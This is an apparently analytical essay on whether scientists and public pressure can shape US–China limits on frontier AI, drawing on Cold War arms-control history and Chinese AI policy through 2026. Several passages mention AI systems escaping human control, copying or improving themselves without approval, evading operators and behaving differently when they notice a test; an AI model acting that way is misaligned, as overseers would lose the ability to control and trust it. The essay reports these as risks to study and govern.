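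Congress had already cut the MX program before 1985, so the claim that nothing changed before then goes too far. Congress also kept its power over budgets after the marches faded. After the 1984 election, Shultz told Reagan that Congress would not pay for key weapons without meaningful negotiations. The dates therefore best fit an explanation in which protest helped create the American offer and made it hard to withdraw, the deployed missiles made it worth accepting, and Gorbachev accepted it. Kemper, in *More Than a FREEZE*, similarly argues that it makes little sense to credit either the peace movement or diplomacy alone.

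### The scientists' channel to Moscow

Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, could give Soviet leaders technical advice, which the marches did not offer. He knew about high-powered lasers and had helped review Soviet proposals for missile defense in space. After Reagan announced SDI, Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to American scientists to ask whether they still opposed missile defenses. The Federation of American Scientists, chaired by the physicist Frank von Hippel, replied that they did. The two groups began visiting each other in November 1983, the month the official missile talks collapsed.

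Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events, so their account emphasizes what scientists did. It also explains how Velikhov came to be heard. In December 1984 he accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. Three months later Gorbachev was running the country and Velikhov was one of his close advisers.

On August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the US to do the same. Reagan refused. His officials said the Soviets had just finished testing a new generation of warheads, while the US still had its own to test, and that nobody could verify a halt. The Soviets still extended their moratorium several times. Abrams (2001), in a review of Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, credits the moratorium partly to outside scientists and campaigners, and says the idea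 did not come from the Soviet defense or foreign ministries.

Since the US government would not help verify the halt, Velikhov looked for private groups that would. He raised the idea with von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen that October. In May 1986 the two brought several groups to a workshop in Moscow, where Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organization, proposed seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov sought government approval over the weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on July 9.

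The stations relied on a difference between earthquakes and explosions. By the time waves from a distant earthquake reach a detector, most of their energy is at low frequencies, while a small explosion can stand out at higher ones. In September 1979, waves from an earthquake and from a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan reached a Norwegian detector array about a minute apart. The earthquake hid the explosion between 1.2 and 3.2 cycles per second, but between 3.2 and 5.2 the explosion appeared as a sharp spike, even though it was about 4,000 kilometers away and had about a thirtieth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev the recording in July 1986.

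Many members of the Politburo, the Party's top body, disliked letting Americans in. Velikhov later said that when Gorbachev asked him whether the project should go ahead, he replied that the Americans had already arrived. Soviet seismologists had to wait two more years before they could set up in Nevada.

The openness impressed the US House of Representatives. In August 1986 it voted to halt all but the smallest American tests for as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate disagreed and Reagan's administration fought the proposal, so the US kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. Congress forced a halt in a law that President Bush signed in October 1992, seven years after Gorbachev's offer and almost a year after the Soviet Union dissolved. The law also required the government to start negotiating a complete ban, which led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban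 Treaty of 1996.

The scientists had more success with missiles. Studies by Velikhov's committee concluded that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI with cheap countermeasures and did not need to build its own version. If so, SDI was a poor reason to hold up an agreement on missiles in Europe. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's advisers, and the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov both urged him to separate the two issues, Sakharov in public. When Gorbachev told the Politburo in February 1987 that he would separate them, he called the step "our response to the state of public opinion around the world," according to an aide's notes. The experts' findings gave him grounds to think the concession was safe, and he had reason to expect something in return because of Western opinion.

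### The paradox of state strength

Western specialists had not expected any of this. Evangelista points out in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995) that, according to earlier theories, secretive, centralized governments were among the least likely to let foreigners influence their policy, especially on security.

Later writers often use Evangelista's phrase "the paradox of state strength" to mean that a centralized state gives outsiders few ways to influence policy but acts quickly once its leader is persuaded. His 1995 abstract instead describes what happened when the Soviet system opened up after 1989. Foreign disarmament advocates and their Soviet partners became "less constrained in promoting their favored policies" but "less effective in getting them implemented." They could talk to more people, but none of those people could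 order a policy on their own.

In *Institutional Dynamics in Collapsing Empires*, Checkel (1999) explains that the Soviet military and the Party's foreign-policy staff could block new ideas for years, but a leader who wanted change could go around them by appointing allies, directing the press and enlisting the academic institutes. By the 1990s, young researchers in Moscow were amazed at how easily they could reach policymakers, though each now competed with many others.

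According to Checkel, Gorbachev's views changed through learning, not because Soviet society demanded it. He began consulting experts on foreign policy in late 1983, when Soviet relations with the West were at their worst. The experts could not have changed Soviet policy without him. Georgy Arbatov, who headed a Soviet institute that studied the US, had helped write a 1982 international report on "common security", which argued that neither side could be safe unless both felt safe. The next two Soviet leaders did not act on the idea, but Gorbachev adopted it in 1986.

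A policy that depends on one leader can also disappear with him. Because Gorbachev could give orders from the top, he had little reason to create ministries and laws to sustain his policies. After 1991 his approach became one of several competing for influence over Russian foreign policy. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it depended only on one Chinese leader's conviction.

Opening up the system also gave the Soviet public some power. In 1989 the poet Olzhas Suleimenov started a movement in Kazakhstan against the test site there, after underground tests leaked radioactive gas. More than a million people signed its petition. The Soviet government canceled most of the tests planned for that year and held its last test in Kazakhstan that October. But this was four years into Gorbachev's rule. In 1982, after a small group of independent peace activists formed in Moscow, the authorities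 put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital.

### What each channel could do

Western campaigners gave American politicians a way to gain money and votes by supporting arms control, which the scientists could not do. The seismic stations gave supporters of a test ban in Congress a better argument, but Reagan rejected that argument without losing anything. After private experts answered his officials' complaint about verification, the officials cited the need to test new warheads instead.

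The scientists could reach a Soviet leader, explain why a rival's weapon was less frightening than it looked, and bring in foreigners with instruments. Protesters in Bonn or New York could do none of this and could influence Moscow only by changing what Soviet leaders expected Western governments to do. Before 1985, this may have encouraged Soviet leaders to wait.

The protest and expert channels overlapped. Forsberg was a defense analyst before she was a campaigner, and physicists supplied the Freeze movement with facts. Gorbachev also met leaders of Western peace groups. Someone deciding whether to fund protests or expert meetings therefore cannot tell from this history how much either would have achieved alone.

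### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The superpowers' governments owned their nuclear weapons. A missile contractor had one main customer, and when that customer stopped ordering, production stopped. Companies build frontier AI for private customers as well as governments, and expect to earn a great deal from it. A limit on frontier AI would therefore face a kind of business opposition that the INF Treaty did not. Each military also gave up fairly little under the treaty, since both kept thousands of long-range warheads, whereas a strict limit on frontier AI would restrain the most advanced systems that either country has.

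Compliance would also be harder to check. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometers away, and inspectors could watch workers cut up a missile. A training run produces no such signal, and anyone with access to the finished model can copy it. Arms controllers had a similar problem with warheads, which are small and easy to hide. The INF Treaty did not require either side to destroy them, because American officials considered the necessary inspections too intrusive. Negotiators instead limited missiles and launchers, which they could count. An AI treaty might likewise have to limit chips and data centers and leave the models largely unverified.

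Scientists could still prepare for such a treaty before governments want one, as Cochran and Velikhov did. In July 1989 they got permission to test radiation detectors on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. A Soviet helicopter picked up neutrons from a nuclear-armed cruise missile from up to 70 meters away. American negotiators had said nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive inspections. American and Chinese engineers could run a comparable trial on a data center, if both governments allowed it.

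The largest difference from the Soviet case is China's leadership. Gorbachev inherited a stagnant economy, a failing war in Afghanistan and a military budget his country could not afford, so he had much to gain from ending the arms race. Xi Jinping shows no sign of wanting a similar reversal. China is also close behind the US in AI and hopes the technology will make its economy grow. Xi therefore has much less reason than Gorbachev had to accept restraint, even if a Chinese scientist with Velikhov's access asked for it.

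A reformer like Gorbachev may not be essential, though. Leonid Brezhnev was not one, but in 1972 he signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defenses. Soviet officials at first saw nothing wrong with such defenses. American scientists spent years arguing to Soviet colleagues that an enemy could overcome the defenses cheaply and would respond by building more missiles. According to Abrams, Evangelista's book traces how that argument reached the Soviet leadership and contributed to the treaty. The argument was about the Soviet Union's own security, and it did not require Brezhnev to trust the US or reform anything. The equivalent argument today would be that China could not control the most powerful AI systems even if it built them first.

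## Who can persuade China's leaders about AI risk

Some of China's most senior computer scientists already argue that nobody knows how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University, coauthored a paper about an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking. He and his coauthors concluded that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic." Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people were creating a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Gao has lectured to China's top leaders, and Xi Jinping has written to Yao. It is much harder to find out whether the leaders believe the warning and, if so, whether the scientists persuaded them.

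### How an idea reaches the top

Academics have more say in AI policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that Chinese scholars fill the government's advisory committees and that ministries consult them on policy. Ministries also have their own think tanks. The industry ministry's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for example, tests AI models and writes policy papers.

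Scholars and think tanks also write internal reports that circulate only among officials. A leader who thinks a report deserves action may write an instruction on it and send it to a ministry. Universities reward staff whose reports earn such instructions, which encourages them to write what a busy leader wants to read. Foreigners rarely see the reports or the instructions, so they may not know whether an adviser has a great deal of influence or none.

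A few experts get to lecture the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, at its study sessions. Xi usually gives a speech after the lecture. Gao lectured at the first session on AI, in October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, in April 2025. These invitations are limited evidence of influence, because the leadership picks the subject and so was already interested in AI. Gao's lecture also came three years before the paper on catastrophe.

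Once the leaders agree on a position, they communicate it to the ministries through Party documents. A single clause in a Central Committee decision gives officials a reason to draft rules and researchers a reason to request funding, even if its meaning is unclear.

In the best-documented case of experts changing Chinese AI policy, the change loosened the rules. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a draft regulation on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published in April 2023. The draft required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output, which no developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and published specific proposals for changing it, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, adopted many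 of the scholars' suggestions.

Anyone can compare the draft, the proposals and the final text, so this influence is about as well established as influence in China gets. But the scholars were asking for changes in a direction the leadership already favored, because ChatGPT had just shown that China was behind in AI and the economy was weak. A scientist who asks for a limit on frontier AI has to argue against the same priorities of catching up and economic growth.

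### Who carries the warning

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and gives the fullest account of the people involved. Most of the details below come from it.

| Person or body | Role | Known link to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua computer scientist, China's only winner of the Turing Award | Public letter of praise from Xi, 2024 |
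| Xue Lan | Tsinghua scholar of technology policy | Outside adviser to the State Council; chaired the science ministry's committee on AI governance |
| Zeng Yi | AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of the same committee; directs an AI safety institute in Beijing |
| Fu Ying | Head of a Tsinghua center on international security | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Head of a Tsinghua AI institute, former president of Baidu | No comparable post, though well connected in industry |
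| Concordia AI | Beijing social enterprise that organizes safety forums and tracks risks | No formal role |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of existing research bodies | Government support, in an unclear form |

Xue has the most useful position for changing policy, because the State Council runs the ministries that write AI rules. Yao has more prestige, but Xi's letter praising Yao's scientific work does not mean Xi wanted advice on AI risk. Zeng signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and has briefed the UN Security Council. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a discussion of superintelligence between Zeng and one of its commentators (Peng and Zeng, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). This suggests that the editors considered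 the subject acceptable, but not that the leadership shared Zeng's views.

Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) reported that Zhang wanted companies to spend at least 10 percent of their AI capital on safety, while Yao and Xue had joined a call for a third of research and development budgets to go to safety. At the time, according to Concordia AI, the Chinese state had not yet made any major investment in safety research. Fu Jie, one of the few people in the field, spent less than 30 percent of his working time on it, partly for lack of funding. But the monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review.

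CnAISDA is less powerful than it looks. Its founders presented it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but the British institute had more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. Singer and his coauthors found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff or budget, and its website was only in English. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. They concluded that it mainly served to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it more for that reason than out of fear of catastrophe.

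### From a ministry committee to the Party's theory journal

AI risk nonetheless now appears in official documents. The table lists where it appears and shows how strong the evidence is that the scientists put it there.

| Date | Step | Evidence of the scientists' influence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's committee | Documented: Xue chaired the committee |
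| October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | Inferred from wording |
| July 2024 | Decision of the Third Plenum, a major Central Committee meeting | Inferred from timing |
| September 2024 | First AI Safety Governance Framework | Inferred from wording |
| February 2025 | Launch of CnAISDA | Documented in interviews |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | Inferred from timing and wording |
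| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Inferred from timing |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Inferred from wording |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Inferred from wording |
| November 2026 | Article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | Inferred from wording |

The 2021 norms included a request that developers "ensure that AI is always under human control." Xi's initiative contained nearly the same words two years later, so whoever drafted it had probably read the norms or consulted someone who had, but no one has published an account of the drafting.

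Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. The first statement was published after Xi had launched the initiative, so the phrase cannot have come from the dialogues. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for frontier AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The signatories included Peng Zhang, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, as well as academics.

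Four months later, the Third Plenum called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." Sheehan interprets the clause by its position in the text. It follows food safety, drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on large-scale threats to the public, and the Party deals with AI-generated content elsewhere, so the leaders probably did not mean censorship. But the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations but not loss of control. In a follow-up article in the People's Daily, an official from Jiangsu province came closer to that concern by calling for research on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Drafting a plenum decision takes months and happens in secret, and only the timing connects this clause to the scientists' meeting in March.

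The first AI Safety Governance Framework came from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. It warned that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with people for control. These warnings resemble the red lines, but by 2024 they were common in AI safety papers around the world, so the drafters could have found them elsewhere.

At the April 2025 study session, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer, Elmgren and Guest take this as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. Two months earlier, a CnAISDA document had asked for early warning of AI systems that could be catastrophic for humanity. (The English text asks for warning *thresholds*, which is more demanding, but the Chinese text does not.) But the Third Plenum had used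 very similar language about biosecurity. Chinese officials prescribe monitoring, warning and emergency response for most disasters, so Xi's speechwriters could have included them without advice from AI scientists.

That July, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event found detailed safety proposals in the government's new action plan but no clear way to carry them out. In September, TC260's non-binding Framework 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The first version, also non-binding, already covered this danger, so Xi's remarks in April can at most explain the added emphasis.

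Timing is poor evidence that scientists' warnings influenced officials, because official texts on AI risk became so frequent. The table lists six between October 2023 and September 2025. A warning published on a random day in that period would have had about a four in five chance of being followed by an official text within six months, even if no official had read the warning.

In July 2026, Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time. According to Xinhua's summary, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), he said AI should be a tool that people can trust and again mentioned the monitoring and warning systems. He also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), an explanation of Xi's metaphors by the state broadcaster CCTV, equates speed with development and steadiness with safety and says China can neglect neither.

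Experts pick up phrases from China's leaders as well as supplying them. After the speech, a Party journal in Jiangsu asked professors to answer questions Xi had posed, including how people should get along with machines that have begun to think. The dean of international relations at Peking University answers that question in Tang (2026), *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*. An expert who sounds like Xi may therefore be repeating him, so shared wording is weaker evidence that the expert influenced the leadership unless the expert used it first.

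The strongest language so far appeared in *Qiushi* on November 16, 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Gao's paper had discussed the same kind of explosion five years earlier. Qing Yuan also repeats both older formulas, one on human control and the other on monitoring and warning.

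jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers this the strongest statement on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. *Qiushi*'s website ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests the editors did not regret publishing it. But the article does not call for slowing down. It recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which would not address an intelligence explosion.

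### Why belief may not lead to restraint

Gao shows that a scientist can accept the danger and still oppose limits. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, 2026, Gao rejected American calls to slow frontier research. "Development is paramount," Gao said, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. This position need not contradict the 2021 paper, because in 2024 Gao described human-level general AI as a distant possibility, and a catastrophe that is decades away is a reason to do research but not to stop training models.

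A major state-affiliated think tank reasoned the same way in a report that Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes. The think tank accepted that general AI could escape human control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon. The disagreement with people like these is therefore largely about timing. More arguments that superintelligence would be dangerous will not persuade them much, but evidence that AI is close to improving itself might. Chinese companies are beginning to provide some of that evidence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," jacquesthibs reports.

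Economic growth is the main competing priority. Chinese policy scholars often quote a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Singer and Sheehan argue that the government tightens control over AI when it feels technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosens it when both are weak. In 2025, Chinese models were doing well but the economy was not. If they are right, an economic recovery could do more than briefings on AI risk to make Beijing willing to restrain its AI companies. But they base the pattern on only a few years of policy, and past tightening mostly targeted content and the power of tech companies, not frontier risk.

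The advisers also depend on the state they advise. University presidents are generally Party officials, and research priorities follow national goals. In 2025 some employees of the AI company DeepSeek reportedly had to hand in their passports, and the authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political aims seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies. An adviser can recommend better testing without much risk, but recommending that China stop short of matching the most advanced American AI would be far riskier for their career unless Xi had already shown interest in the idea.

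The Chinese term for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and officials use it for anything from runaway AI to a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen. China's early AI regulations required *anquan* evaluations, largely to keep politically sensitive material offline. Some of CnAISDA's members test both whether a model damages China's image and whether it helps people make dangerous chemicals. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of assessments in 2026. A foreign observer needs to know what the tests in such a program measure before counting it as progress on frontier risk.

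The Party's concern with control could also help the scientists. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), sees China's AI race as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. The Party does not tolerate independent trade unions, so it has an obvious reason to worry about AI that does not follow orders. This argument may be more persuasive in Beijing than one about the survival of humanity, just as Soviet scientists did best with arguments about their own country's security. The danger is that it could also lead to AI that obeys the Party perfectly.

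Officials also suspect that safety is a pretext for holding China back. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slower development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Chinese media covered this but the government did not react. Then, on September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in which he called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China. The foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark was a response to this essay, and the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War script."

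Amodei's essay was more prominent than the earlier statements, which may account for some of the difference. But the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how the essay treated China and barely discussed the slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, quoted experts who said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Two days earlier, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) had argued against racing because even the winner would not escape the dangers.

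Sheehan and Zhuang found that some influential members of China's AI policy community were privately interested in pacing as a response to frontier risks, though these members are unnamed and nobody knows how many there are. Most of the wider community doubted the motives of those proposing it or doubted that it could work. A proposal that also binds American companies and includes a way to check compliance can, at least in principle, answer these doubts.

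### What foreign experts can do

A foreigner is very unlikely to brief the Politburo, but can give useful material to Chinese experts who might. This has worked at least twice. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, Chinese experts began to want one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea, and China's counterpart, CnAISDA, followed eight months later. The second case began when AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. An alliance guided by China's industry ministry then produced a domestic version, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. In both cases the Chinese side copied something that already existed abroad and gave up little by doing so.

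Testing methods could spread in the same way. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes sharing tests for whether a model can design new pathogens or evade its operators. Some of this knowledge would also help a rival build more capable systems. Sheehan would accept sharing a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, but would discuss only the general approach where sharing looked riskier. At a Brookings panel in October 2026, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggested working on the problem of models that behave differently when they notice a test, and on sandboxes that could contain them.

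Each side can also use talks to learn how seriously the other has thought about a danger. If Chinese experts say they test for loss of control, Americans can ask which tests they run, what result would worry them and what they would do next. Vague answers would suggest that they have done little work on it, while good ones would show that somebody understands the problem, though not that the government will act on it.

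Sheehan opposes letting China trade safety work for looser chip controls, arguing that a government that acts only as a concession will do the work badly. This is convincing for laboratory research, which needs people who care whether it succeeds, but less so for a limit that inspectors can check. The Soviet Union, for example, cut up missiles in front of American inspectors without needing to believe in disarmament.

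Expert talks often involve the same few people. Yao helps run the International Dialogues, coauthored a 2023 paper on extreme AI risks and advised on an international scientific report commissioned by the British government. Xue coauthored the same paper and signed two of the dialogues' first three statements. Their signatures give a statement great authority, but Beijing would learn little from another one because it already knows their views. A dialogue would probably accomplish more if it included a doubter like Gao, or an economic planner who believes safety rules will slow growth.

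Talks can also fail because nobody reports them to senior officials. Chinese participants may write an internal report afterward, or may have come mainly to learn what Americans are thinking, and their foreign counterparts usually cannot tell which. Kyle Chan of Brookings argued at the October panel that an official dialogue matters because it gives Chinese participants a "green light from the top." Without that approval, a Chinese official has little to gain from passing on an American idea. Even official talks can bring together mismatched delegations. In Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical specialists to discuss AI safety, while China sent a delegation more focused on foreign affairs, and the talks stalled.

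China may also take part in international AI governance only to avoid being left out. Sheehan noted that Chinese officials feared exclusion, and so had reason to sign the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit whether or not they shared the concerns in it. American policy creates further obstacles. The US has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to CnAISDA, on an export blacklist, and members of Congress have proposed restricting joint AI research with China.

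Much of the evidence that expert contacts work comes from people who organize them. Scott Singer, the lead author on CnAISDA and coauthor of the history of Chinese AI policy, convenes track 2 talks between American and Chinese AI experts, and Concordia AI hosts safety forums. They know the participants better than anyone else, but they have a reason to think the meetings matter. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was more doubtful. At the Brookings panel, he said arms control was not a suitable model for AI at this stage because the United States and China see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

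### What success would look like

An official who attends a dialogue and later sends back a question has probably discussed it with someone back in China. Another good sign would be the government sending people from its economic planning agency or security services, who have more power to block a limit on AI than professors have to bring one about. Dialogue organizers can record both signs without access to secret documents.

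Better evidence would be a specific phrase or test that appears in a dialogue and later in a rule. "Human control" is too common to trace. The dialogues' red line on AI that copies itself is more distinctive. If a Chinese standard required developers to test for that, using the scientists' definition, the match would probably not be a coincidence.

TC260 may be heading in this direction. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on the security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The report proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Most of it concerns data leaks and other everyday failures, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI thinks those measures suggest some concern about loss of control. But an ordinary company would want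 them too, if only to stop an agent from deleting its files, so they are not evidence that the scientists' warnings influenced the report.

A technical standard can become binding in China once regulators rely on it. After the 2023 regulation on generative AI, TC260 wrote the detailed requirements for complying with it. If regulators relied on a similar standard for frontier risk, a company might have to prove, before releasing a model, that it cannot escape human control. The scientists would then have helped to create a binding rule, but a company whose model passed could immediately start training a more powerful one.

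## How domestic pressure enters US-China negotiations

China would probably cap the training of powerful AI models only as part of a bargain with the United States, and American voters can influence that bargain by changing what their government will accept. The two countries resumed talks about AI in 2026, so there is now a record to check for signs of that influence.

### An invented bargain

Deals to limit AI can be placed on a scale of strictness from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt). In this invented example, Washington would accept any deal from 1 to 4 and Beijing any deal from 3 to 6, so they can agree on anything from 3 to 4. Washington would reject a stricter deal because the president would lose more support, from AI companies and from people who distrust China, than the deal would gain. A mass movement can change that balance of support.

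| American movement | Washington accepts | Beijing accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Rewards any deal | 1 to 7 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| Rewards deals of 5 or more, punishes weaker ones | 5 to 7 | 3 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Punishes every deal below 7 | 7 at most | 3 to 6 | None |

Schelling argued that a constrained negotiator may get better terms. Suppose higher numbers mean stricter terms, and Beijing will accept nothing above 6. If an American movement insists on at least 5, US officials could truthfully tell Beijing that nothing weaker would survive at home. If the movement insists on 7, the same tactic gets nothing, because Beijing won't agree to terms that strict.

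Campaigners do not know the strictest deal Beijing would accept. Suppose that limit is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6 or 7 on a scale of strictness, and that any deal reached is the weakest the movement will tolerate. Suppose also that a deal is worth its strictness and that no deal is worth 0. Demanding 4 then has the highest average value, 4, because Beijing always accepts it. Demanding 5 works three times in four and averages 3.75, demanding 6 averages 3, and demanding 7 averages 1.75.

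But if any deal below 6 is worthless because it is too weak to prevent a catastrophe, the best strategy is to demand 6. Campaigners who argue over whether to accept a weak treaty may therefore agree about tactics but disagree about whether weak treaties do any good.

A movement can also weaken the American negotiating position by winning limits on AI companies at home. Suppose Beijing wants American companies restrained more than it minds restraining its own. It then gains by signing a treaty that binds both countries. But if Congress has already restricted American companies, Beijing has what it wanted and would only lose by signing.

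Congress could pass a cap that lapses unless China accepts a similar one by a fixed date. For this to work, Beijing would have to believe that Congress would let the cap lapse, which would be hard to believe if a powerful movement had just fought to pass it.

*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that OpenAI cut back its own development. Both American companies slowed without getting a Chinese promise in return, but neither slowed enough to show how Beijing would respond to a real cap.

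### Summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Before 2026, the two governments mostly met on AI at large international summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, both signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it committed them to nothing specific. In Seoul in May 2024, the main result was promises from companies, and China's government did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration and the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the audience there that worrying about safety would not win the future. In Delhi in February 2026, both countries endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

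PauseAI and other groups held small protests around some of these meetings. None of the declarations limited what anyone could build, so the summits show only that both governments will sign a text that requires very little of them.

The one firm-sounding promise came from a meeting in Lima in November 2024, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the pledge. They gave up little by making it, since neither military had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no way to verify compliance.

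### How AI got onto the 2026 agenda

Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the two governments discussed AI only lightly and that neither one's readout explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the visit helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue."

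On July 21, Reuters reported that the United States and China were planning talks on AI, the first official ones of Trump's presidency, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Trump confirmed the report two days later and said that he and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing. Asia Times (2026), the source for this chronology, adds that the talks were expected to cover intellectual property. American officials accused Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American models.

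Bessent then met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20 for trade talks, four days before Xi was due at the White House. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used the New York meetings to press for a channel through which each country could warn the other of AI incidents. The next day, Trump had still not decided whether to approve it, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026).

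### Two texts of the September agreement

Trump approved the AI communication channel with China. Late on September 25, the White House published its account of the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) includes the passage on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's version as the seventh of eight points.

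| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

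The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the talks are about machines that surpass people. China still says "artificial intelligence" in public. The difference would matter more if the texts created obligations, since a treaty would have to define which systems it covered.

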